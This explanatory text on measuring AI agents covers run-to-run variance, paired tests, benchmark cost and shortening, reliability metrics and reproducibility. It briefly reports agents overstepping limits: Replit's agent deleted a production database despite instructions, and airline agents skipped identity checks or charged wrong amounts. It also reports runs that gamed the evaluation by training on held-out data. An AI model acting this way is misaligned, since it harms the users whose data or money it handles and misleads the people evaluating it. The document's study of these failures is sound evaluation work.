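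Two agents with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in consistency. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others has a pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5 of 50%. An agent that has a 50% chance of solving each task on each run also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@5 is 97% and its pass^5 is 3%.

DeepSWE in R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, is between these extremes. Its pass@1 was 34.4%, its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. If it had the same 34.4% chance on every task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 below 1%. Much of its success therefore depends on which task it gets. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was steadier, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

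A user benefits from a high pass@k only if something can pick out the successful attempt, such as a reliable set of tests for a program. For an agent that charges customers' cards, pass^k is more useful because a later success doesn't undo an earlier mistake. Pass^k also measures an agent's consistency, which is part of its reliability.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a developer runs the old and new versions of an agent n times each on a fixed set of tasks to find out whether the new one is better. If each version's scores have a standard deviation of σ between runs, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of σ × √(2/n).

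In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the developer announces a difference only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The developer also wants an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of size Δ, which statisticians call 80% power. For this, Δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2 × (2.80 × σ / Δ)²

Bjarnason and colleagues found a median σ of 1.5 points. At that σ, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 2 × 2.1² = 8.8, rounded up to 9 runs of each version. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs, so detecting a 1-point improvement takes 2 × 4.2² = 35.3, rounded up to 36.

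These numbers are sensitive to σ, which the developer usually has to estimate from a few trial runs. Across the 12 combinations, σ ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, so detecting a 2-point improvement would take 2 to 13 runs. Tests with too few runs also tend to exaggerate the improvements they detect, because only a large, lucky difference passes the threshold.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a case in which one version of a system led another by 0.054 on a set of five tasks, largely because of a 0.300 lead on one of them. After three more runs of each version, the lead was 0.0035, and both versions had scored exactly 0.800 on that task in each of those runs.

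### Comparing results task by task

Repeating runs doesn't help with the choice of tasks, but a paired comparison does. If two agents attempt the same tasks, the tester can compare their results on each task instead of comparing only the totals. An unusually hard task then lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference. If SE is the standard error of each agent's score and r is the correlation between the two agents' results across tasks, then

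If both agents have the same standard error (SE), Miller's formula for the standard error of the difference becomes SE × √(2 × (1 − r)), where r is the correlation between their scores. When r is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference without requiring extra runs.

Here are invented results for two agents on 100 tasks.

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 46 | 14 |
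| A fails | 4 | 36 |

A solves 60 tasks and B solves 50. If the tester treats the two scores as unrelated, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −4 to 24 points, so B could be better. If the tester pairs the results by task, it runs from 2 to 18 points. McNemar's test, which Jarmak recommends for pass/fail results, uses only the 18 tasks that exactly one agent solved, 14 by A and 4 by B. If the agents were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that solved any of these tasks, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time.

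Pairing requires both systems to receive tasks that are identical in practice. Jarmak abandoned one planned paired comparison because one system would have received a modified copy of the program and the other the original. Pairing also doesn't cancel the luck of individual attempts, because one system's luck on a task is independent of the other's, so a good comparison also needs repeated runs. In an example by Miller with 198 paired questions, the smallest difference that a tester can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 with ten. Unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6.

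A further problem is that tasks often come in groups. A reading test may have many questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get several of them wrong. The ordinary standard error treats these as independent mistakes. To correct this, Miller uses clustered standard errors, which add a term for how much the results within each group move together:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

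Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all such pairs, counting each in both orders.

Correcting for groups of related questions can make the standard error much larger. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the ordinary one. It was almost twice the ordinary one on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. Repeated attempts at one task also form a group, so a tester who runs 50 tasks ten times each and treats the 500 results as independent tasks will get an error bar that is too small.

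### One task, 52 runs per agent

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single task. Each agent received a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, and tried to improve it. The researchers then tested the program on a million flights the agent never saw. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, and the original program scored 0.7148. The researchers tested six agents, pairing each of three scaffolds with two models, and ran each agent 52 times.

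Every run that followed the rules improved the program, but the results barely distinguished the agents. The six agents' averages were within 0.0095 of each other, while the typical standard deviation between runs of one agent was 0.0107. When two scaffolds with the same model were compared using three runs each, the one with the lower overall average came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. The researchers estimated that detecting even the largest difference between two scaffolds with the same model would take about 66 runs of each. They picked that difference after seeing the results, so a planned study might need more.

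A few runs were still useful for getting a better program. Making three attempts, rejecting any that broke the rules, and keeping the one that scored best on data the agent was allowed to use raised the median final score by 0.0081 compared with a single attempt. That is almost as much as the gap between the best and worst agents' averages. Rejecting invalid attempts is essential, because someone who simply kept the highest score would probably have picked a program that broke the rules. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation, and these ten included the seven highest scores.

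Even 52 runs don't show how the agents would rank on another task. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the finished programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement over the original program remained. More runs on the first year's flights would have measured the improvement on those flights more precisely, but they would not have revealed this loss.

### What repeated evaluation costs

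*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collected the costs of HAL's runs. The median run on the 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini cost $163, and the most expensive cost $1,600. On GAIA, the median was $140 and the maximum was $2,829. Running one agent once on seven of HAL's benchmarks cost about $800 at the median prices.

At the median of $3.26 per software task, nine runs on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would cost about $14,700 for each agent. Detecting the same 2-point improvement with the 50-task version would cost about as much. With a tenth of the tasks, the standard deviation between runs would be about three times as large, so the tester would need roughly 88 runs instead of nine, for about the same total number of attempts.

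To estimate general ability, a tester should spread a fixed number of attempts over as many different tasks as possible. With DeepSWE's figures, one attempt at each of 500 tasks gives a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 5.0 points for ten attempts at each of 50 tasks. Repeated attempts are worth making when the tester has run out of suitable tasks or wants to measure pass^k.

### Testing on fewer tasks

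Another way to save money is to leave out the least informative tasks. Researchers first did this for language models. As Ndzomga recounts, Perlitz and colleagues developed a measure of how a benchmark's design choices affect its reliability, along with a cheaper way of running HELM that keeps the ranking reliable. Polo and colleagues estimated models' scores on HELM and MMLU from a small set of carefully chosen examples. Agent benchmarks are harder to shorten because they have fewer tasks, and a selection that works for one scaffold may not work for another.

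Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. A task that every agent solves, or that every agent fails, can't be used to tell them apart. In the Rasch model, which comes from the theory of exams, a task's information about ability is p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of solving it. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 when p is 30% or 70%, and less than 0.05 for a task that only one agent in twenty solves.

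Ndzomga tested the method on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and seven of HAL's benchmarks. Each test used some of the agents to select tasks and the others to check whether the shorter benchmark ranked agents in the same order as the full one. The table leaves out SciCode, where the method failed.

| Benchmark | All tasks | Tasks kept | Rank correlation, new scaffolds | Rank correlation, later agents | Median saving per run |
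|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | 0.98 | – |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 0.93 | 0.97 | $70 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 21 | 0.90 | 0.97 | $95 |
| USACO | 307 | 93 | – | 0.95 | $39 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 28 | 0.96 | 0.95 | $10 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | 0.91 | 0.90 | $44 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 0.91 | 0.93 | $189 |

Randomly chosen tasks often did well too, but not reliably. On Online Mind2Web, the rank correlation for random selections of the same size ranged from 0.54 to 0.96. The hardest tasks were the worst choice because most agents failed nearly all of them.

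The shorter benchmarks were much worse at predicting scores than ranks. With the best selection method for each benchmark, predictions for agents left out one at a time explained 90% of the variation in scores on the full benchmark, but only 65% when the agents used a new scaffold. The average rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92.

| Agent | Easy tasks solved | Medium tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Score on all ten | Score on medium tasks |
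|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 60% | 75% |
| C | 3 | 4 | 0 | 70% | 100% |
| D | 3 | 4 | 2 | 90% | 100% |

The medium tasks put A, B and C in the right order but exaggerate the gaps between them. A formula fitted to these three agents could convert the short scores into full ones, because all three solve every easy task and no hard ones. It would fail for D, which solves two hard tasks but would get a predicted score of 70%, the same as C. A shorter benchmark can therefore get the ranking wrong as well as the scores when a new agent is much better than its predecessors. Ndzomga recommends a full run after any large jump in ability, and occasional full runs to check that the selection still works.

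The method also needs enough medium-difficulty tasks and enough earlier agents. SciCode had only four tasks in the 30–70% band, and its average rank correlation was 0.74. A new benchmark needs full runs of at least five to ten agents before the selection is usable, and about fifteen before it is stable.

The high correlations probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. Most of HAL's data come from single runs, and the full score includes the attempts used for the short one, so a lucky run raises both. With one attempt per agent, a tester also can't distinguish a task that the better half of the agents always solve from one that every agent solves half the time. Both have a pass rate of 50%, but only the first helps rank the agents. Terminal-Bench avoids much of this problem by giving each agent five attempts per task.

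Even a good rank correlation allows some mistakes. With new scaffolds, the best selection method for each benchmark still put about one pair of agents in ten in the wrong order. Most of those pairs probably had similar scores, and such pairs matter most to a buyer choosing among the leaders. A short benchmark is therefore best used to find the leading few agents, and the money it saves can pay for repeated runs of those agents on the full set of tasks.

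## Reliability metrics for agents

A company that wants an agent to handle refunds needs to know more than how steady the agent's results are across repeated runs. Customers will word the same request in different ways, tools will sometimes fail, and some of the agent's mistakes will do far more harm than others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposed twelve metrics for these properties and applied them to 15 models. Several of the researchers also built HAL. HELM's list of metrics inspired theirs, which is the closest counterpart to it for agents.

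### Four dimensions from safety engineering

The researchers looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and chemical plants, and found four concerns in all of these fields:

- consistency, or whether a system behaves the same way each time under the same conditions (US aviation rules require this of flight-critical software)
- robustness, or whether it still works when conditions change (aircraft sensors have to pass tests in extreme temperatures and vibration)
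- predictability, or whether anyone can tell when it is likely to fail (the US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways in which a reactor could fail)
- safety, or how much harm its failures do (aviation aims for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours)

An agent can do badly on any of these reliability metrics despite a good average score. In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database although it had explicit instructions not to make such changes. New York City's chatbot for businesses gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have revealed these weaknesses before release. That is plausible, but they reached this conclusion after the failures and didn't test the products.

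The researchers also use "reliability" more loosely than engineers, for whom it means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Calculating that probability requires an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands and known operating conditions. None of these exists yet for agents, which may have to deal with any website or request. They present their metrics as a working substitute that lets people compare agents while the theory develops.

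Agent tests also provide far less evidence than aviation regulators demand. Five runs of 26 customer-service tasks give 130 attempts per agent. Even if none of them contained a serious violation, the true rate could be as high as about 2% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 attempts without a violation. Tests of this size can identify agents that fail often, but they can't establish that serious violations are very rare.

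### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The study used the 165 web research tasks of GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench (also written TAU-bench), leaving out 24 faulty ones. It tested models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each agent attempted each task five times under normal conditions, at temperature 0 where the model supported that setting. The researchers then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats.

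The table shows the twelve metrics, with scores for two OpenAI models from December 2025 and April 2026. The scores come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. All metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | How it works | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed | 0.795 | 0.829 |
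| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs | 0.857 | 0.883 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps that must change to turn one run into another | 0.754 | 0.815 |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−average relative spread of cost, time and calls) | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools / normal accuracy, at most 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
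| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats / normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.894 | 0.919 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions / normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − expected calibration error | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success | 0.567 | 0.720 |
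| Predictability | Brier | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of attempts without a rule violation | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity of the violations | 0.375 | 0.400 |

GPT-5.2 solved 60.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 79.5%. These figures match 47 and 62 successes in 78 attempts, so they seem to come from three runs per task rather than the five the paper describes.

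### Consistency

The formula for outcome consistency gives these scores for a task with five runs.

| Successes | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by this measure, because the measure is designed to assess consistency separately from success. The score is therefore useful only alongside the agent's accuracy.

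Outcome consistency barely changed from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 solved more tasks every time. Their scores imply that GPT-5.2 solved 12 or 13 of the 26 tasks every time and had mixed results on six, while GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 every time and had mixed results on five. Pass^3, the chance that three attempts all succeed, rose from about 48% to about 71%, and an airline would consider this a big improvement. Most of the gain came from having fewer tasks that always failed, and those had already counted as perfectly consistent.

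The number of runs also affects the outcome consistency score. A task that an agent solves half the time, at random, gets an average score of 0.33 with three runs, 0.20 with five, and close to zero with very many. Scores are therefore comparable only between agents tested with the same number of runs.

The formula in the paper's February 2026 preprint mistakenly gave every task with mixed results the same score, whether the agent had succeeded three times out of five or four. Readers pointed out the error, and the researchers corrected it for the version accepted at ICML, a machine learning conference. Figures from before the correction still circulate, including the 30% to 75% range for outcome consistency in Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's essay about the preprint, *New Paper*.

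The next two metrics compare the steps an agent takes in different runs, one by the mix of actions and the other by their order. Suppose an agent looks up a booking, checks the rules, asks the customer to confirm, changes the flight and charges the card. In a second run, it asks the customer before checking the rules. The mix of actions is the same, so the first score is 1. Two of the five steps must be replaced to turn one sequence into the other, so the score for order is 0.6. The order can matter even if both runs succeed. An agent that charges a card before checking whether a seat is available could leave the customer charged without a booking if something interrupts it.

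Agents generally chose similar actions from run to run, but the order of those actions varied more. Their use of computing resources also varied, especially on GAIA, where costs became less predictable on harder tasks for most models. Outcome consistency remained low, and even the newest models didn't improve reliably on both benchmarks.

Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming assistant that produces the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be nearly useless. Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggest that users leave out or reweight any metric that conflicts with their purpose.

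### Robustness to faults, formats and wording

Each robustness score is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 60% to 48% gets 0.8. The cap removes chance gains but not chance losses, so chance alone can push the average score a little below 1.

To test sensitivity to wording, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. To test sensitivity to the environment, they changed the format of data and tools but not their meaning. For example, the field `flight_number` became `flightNumber`, and a departure at 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. To test how agents handle faults, they wrapped the tools in software that gave each call a 0.2 probability of a problem, usually a time-out or an error message.

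Most models scored close to 1 for faults and changed formats, but their scores for rewording varied widely. The drops were larger on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas on GAIA it can lead the agent to run a completely different web search.

They find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but not with new wording. Their method of testing faults may partly explain this. In their published pseudocode, the software triggers a fault in 20% of calls, but it also retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent sees a fault in about 2% of its calls. An agent that makes ten calls during a task would have about an 80% chance of never seeing one.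 Nine in ten of the faults are also obvious errors, and only the rest involve missing or garbled data that an agent might not notice.

Some of the rewordings may have changed the task as well as its wording. In one GAIA-style example, a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located becomes "whats the population of paris", so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. Other rewordings could make a task harder by dropping a detail. The results show that many agents are sensitive to wording, but not that they are more sensitive to wording than to faults of comparable severity.

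*ReliabilityBench* (2026) passes injected faults directly to the agent and combines them with reworded tasks, distracting information and corrections partway through a task. Testing these conditions together is more realistic because customers can send badly worded requests while a tool is down. However, the paper's experiments cover only 20 tasks and two older models, with two trials per condition.

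### Predictability

After each task, the agent rates its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. Calibration compares these ratings with the success rate, as HELM's metric does with probabilities. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed; random ratings would score 0.5. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination.

Calibration improved clearly over the two years, especially for Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. Discrimination matters more than calibration for a company that wants people to check only the doubtful cases.

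Even on τ-bench, most agents' confidence ratings were of little practical use. Dropping the tasks an agent was least confident about raised accuracy on the rest hardly more than dropping tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. All the agents were also overconfident on this benchmark.

A review of the preprint on PREreview, a platform where researchers comment on each other's papers, objects that the wording of the question can affect such self-reported confidence. Rabanser and colleagues respond that most users have no alternative, because the companies' interfaces don't give access to the model's internals. Their results show what a user could learn by asking, though different wording might produce different scores.

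### Why safety has its own score

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because averaging could hide rare but severe failures.

An agent can violate a rule and still complete its task. For example, it might skip an identity check because the caller has mentioned a booking number, and then make the right change for the right person. The next caller could be an impostor who has guessed the number, so the violation counts even though it did no harm. When an attempt contains violations, the most severe one gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is then

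safety = 1 − (share of attempts with violations × average severity weight)

GPT-5.5's safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96, where 0.064 corresponds to five attempts with violations out of 78. Given the paper's weights, one or two of the five must have been in the highest severity class, which few readers would guess from the score. Including safety in the overall average would have raised GPT-5.5's reliability from 0.89 to 0.90.

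The separate score is still an average, so it only partly solves the problem. An agent that causes a disaster once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise follows every rule would score 0.999. The formula also counts four minor violations the same as one in the highest class. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent would learn more from the paper's counts of violations by severity and type. Recent models had far fewer violations than older ones, and the most common type was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

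GPT-4o judged the violations and their severity by reading the traces, and the researchers list checking its judgments against human ones as future work. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged even 2% of clean attempts, that would account for one or two of GPT-5.5's five violations.

### Has reliability lagged behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which capability rose rapidly. The overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. These results cover 15 models, with one scaffold per benchmark. They could differ with a scaffold that retries failed calls or asks for confirmation before a payment, and the researchers plan to test products such as Claude Code.

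The size of the lag also depends on the scale. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on the airline tasks rose by 19 points and overall reliability by 8, from 0.81 to 0.89, but reliability started higher and had less room to improve. The share of failed attempts fell by 48% and the distance between the reliability score and 1 fell by 40%, so measured this way the two improved at similar rates. Outcome consistency still clearly lagged, as its distance from 1 fell by only 17%. Comparing remaining distances makes sense because the researchers, in their essay, expect going from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. However, one pair of models isn't enough to overturn the general finding, particularly for GAIA.

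Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own metrics because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder ones. As long as agents make mistakes, two with the same accuracy can differ in consistency, and staff can take over a fixed set of failing tasks more easily than failures that change each time. They accept that separate metrics would be unnecessary for an agent that is always right, since it would also be perfectly consistent and could safely claim full confidence every time. The essay adds that in high-stakes work without supervision, an agent would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the nature of its failures stopped mattering.

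This is a convincing case for measuring more than accuracy, but the preprint describes the metrics as independent of accuracy, and at least two of them are not. An agent that always gave its average success rate as its confidence would have a Brier score of 0.76 at GPT-5.2's accuracy and 0.84 at GPT-5.5's. Higher accuracy alone could therefore explain about half of the actual rise from 0.695 to 0.844. For both models, the predictability score used in the overall average is identical to the Brier score, and its increase accounts for nearly two thirds of the rise in overall reliability.

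Outcome consistency is also necessarily high when accuracy is very high or very low. An agent with 95% or 5% accuracy can't score below 0.81. The researchers found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Another possible reason is that small models fail more tasks on every run. Comparing models with similar accuracy would help separate the two explanations.

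The PREreview reviewer warns that correlated metrics may count the same strength twice, and asks for an analysis of how the twelve metrics are related. The reviewer also notes that equal weights won't suit every use, since a bank will care more about violations than about variable running costs.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are reliable on questions most people find easy. The Google benchmark has 544 prompts, such as one to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each prompt needs a single answer and no tools, so the results reflect the model rather than a scaffold. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants.

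*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score on this stricter measure, at 92.4%. Unlike outcome consistency, the measure gives no credit to a model that fails every time.

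The drop from about 97% to 86% is roughly what we would expect if errors were independent, since a model with a 97% chance of getting each of four answers right would then get all four right 88.5% of the time. This suggests that the errors were scattered over many families, because many more families would have been free of errors if the errors had been concentrated in a few. The lower figure isn't evidence of an additional weakness, but scattered errors are harder for a user to work around. This supports Rabanser and colleagues' point that accuracy alone isn't enough, even for models that are right 97% of the time.

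Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it leaves out the many easy questions that all five models answered correctly every time, so the scores overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. This could be a problem for agents that work from screenshots, such as HAL's SeeAct, although the exam did not test agents.

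## Repeating an evaluation elsewhere

Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent several times in a setup they controlled. To check their scores, which the ACM would call a test of reproducibility, another university has to rebuild that setup, including parts that belong to outside companies and may have changed since.

### What a second team has to match

Suppose a company reports that its agent solved 70% of a benchmark's tasks, and a university repeats the test and gets 64%. The university has to rule out differences between the two setups as the cause of the gap before doubting the company's figure.

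| Part of the setup | What may differ | Can the university control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and grading | The maintainers may have removed tasks or corrected answers | Yes, if the company names the version |
| Scaffold | A new release may have other prompts or tools | Yes, if the old release is still available |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, output limit, number of attempts | Mostly, though some interfaces fix the temperature |
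| Model endpoint (the address to which the scaffold sends its requests) | The provider may have changed or withdrawn the model | Only if the university can run the model itself |
| Hardware | Memory and processors | Yes for its own machines, but not for the provider's |
| Time limits | The limit itself, and how quickly the model responds | The limit, but not the speed of the provider's servers |
| Outside websites | Pages change, and some sites block automated visitors | No, unless the benchmark uses saved copies |

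Benchmarks that use live websites, such as Online Mind2Web, are hard to repeat because the sites may change between tests. For example, a shop may redesign its checkout. Testing on saved copies would solve this, but it wouldn't show how an agent handles the real site.

On three of HAL's benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had run into at least one obstacle in their environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. A second team whose environment has different faults could get a different score from the same agent.

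Even identical runs can differ by several points, so the university should also repeat its own test before looking for other causes.

### How memory limits change a score

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of how hardware affects scores. When the company ran the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

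Each task runs in a container with its own share of a computer's memory and processors. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount for every task, but a tester has to turn this into two settings, a guaranteed allocation that the system reserves for the container and a kill limit at which the system shuts the container down.

Anthropic had set both the guaranteed memory and the kill limit to the recommended amount. If that amount is 2 gigabytes and the agent's program briefly needs 2.1, the system kills the container and the attempt fails. With 2 gigabytes guaranteed and a kill limit of 6, the program would finish. The provider behind the official leaderboard allowed programs to exceed the recommended amount briefly.

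Anthropic measured the effect by running the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. Three of the six settings show the pattern.

| Kill limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
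| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing memory to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. It kept nearly 4% of attempts from crashing, but the success rate hardly rose because most of the agents in those attempts weren't on the way to a correct solution.

Beyond that point, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt that avoided an infrastructure error had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to agents now being able to use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages.

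In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some language models start by installing the usual data science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. A memory limit can therefore change which model scores highest, as well as all of their scores.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic gave agents up to five times the usual memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. The success rate was 1.54 percentage points higher with the most memory than with the least, or about 35 more successes in 2,270 attempts.

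Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed allocation and the kill limit, and set them so that scores at either level are within noise of each other. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. The 3-point threshold is a sensible rule of thumb, but it comes mainly from one benchmark and one company's models. It is probably too strict for SWE-bench and too lenient when one tester sets no memory limit and another enforces a tight one.

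Terminal-Bench adopted the method for version 4.0. The maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then chose settings that didn't affect the results. They also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Generous time limits make a test easier to repeat, because slow responses from the model's provider are less likely to cause a failure. Anthropic had noticed scores changing with the time of day, though it hadn't measured this formally.

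Even eight hours was sometimes too short for Claude Sonnet 5, which used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

A second team can also use the new version numbers to see which old results are still usable. A change to the first number, for instance from 4.0.0 to 5.0.0, means the tasks or the agent's resources have changed and testers must rerun everything. A change to the second number means only the grading has changed, so testers can regrade their saved work. After a change to the third number, such as for a correction to the documentation, old results remain valid.

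### Models that change behind the same name

Testers can set the same memory limit as the original evaluation, but they usually can't ensure that the model stays the same. While building HAL, Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without notice while keeping the same endpoint. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, could by default serve different quantizations of a model under one name. Quantization stores the weights less precisely, for example as 0.74 instead of 0.7368, which saves memory but can make the answers worse.

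Interfaces change as well. When OpenAI removed an option from o3 and o4-mini that controlled where the model stops writing, several scaffolds broke. LiteLLM, the library HAL uses to translate model calls, didn't support reasoning for GPT-5 at first. A broken scaffold is easier to notice than a change in a model's weights, because the changed model still answers and the only sign may be a slightly different score.

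In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national AI institutes, recommends trying the model on a small exploratory set before the main test and investigating if the results are far from published scores. It suggests using two to five items, which is enough to discover a badly misconfigured model but little else. For example, a model whose accuracy has dropped from 80% to 70% would still answer at least four out of five questions correctly more than half the time.

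A better check is to give the endpoint the same few hundred questions at regular intervals. A tester who compares only the total scores needs about 290 questions each time to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 70%. Comparing the answers question by question would take fewer.

Running an open model on one's own computers prevents silent replacement. However, the network warns that models hosted by testers are especially likely to run in a degraded state, for example because of a wrong chat template or a bug in the software that runs them.

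### What to publish

A second team can explain a difference in scores much more easily if it can see the model's individual answers from the first team's run. Because HELM publishes its raw prompts and completions, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) were able to rerun three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks years later and compare the scores answer by answer in *Every Eval Ever*.

Most differences had a traceable cause. On one benchmark, the two sets of results couldn't be compared because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows, so the same HELM recipe picked different examples. On a reasoning test, HELM's official records for the open model Pythia contained only empty completions, all scored zero, while the new run produced actual answers with low scores. A reader who saw only the averages might have concluded that Pythia was simply bad at the test. On a test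 of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed, and the researchers attribute the remaining differences to randomness in the model's output.

To make such comparisons easier, Batzner and colleagues designed a common format for evaluation results and a public database to hold them. By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results from 31 formats. Each record describes one run in up to five blocks.

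| Block | What it records | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, and whether the result comes from a log, a paper or a leaderboard | Separating developers' own results from independent ones |
| Model | The model's name, and the platform or software that ran it | Finding differences between providers |
| Configuration | Settings such as temperature and number of samples | Repeating the run |
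| Results | The score, its scale, its uncertainty, and whether higher is better | A score of 0.31 is good for toxicity but poor for programming |
| Individual answers (optional) | Prompts, outputs and scores, and tool calls for agents | Finding the answers on which two runs differ |

The results block matters because two metrics may share a name. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. One common script calculates it per token and another per word:

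perplexity per token = e^(total prediction error / number of tokens)

perplexity per word = e^(total prediction error / number of words)

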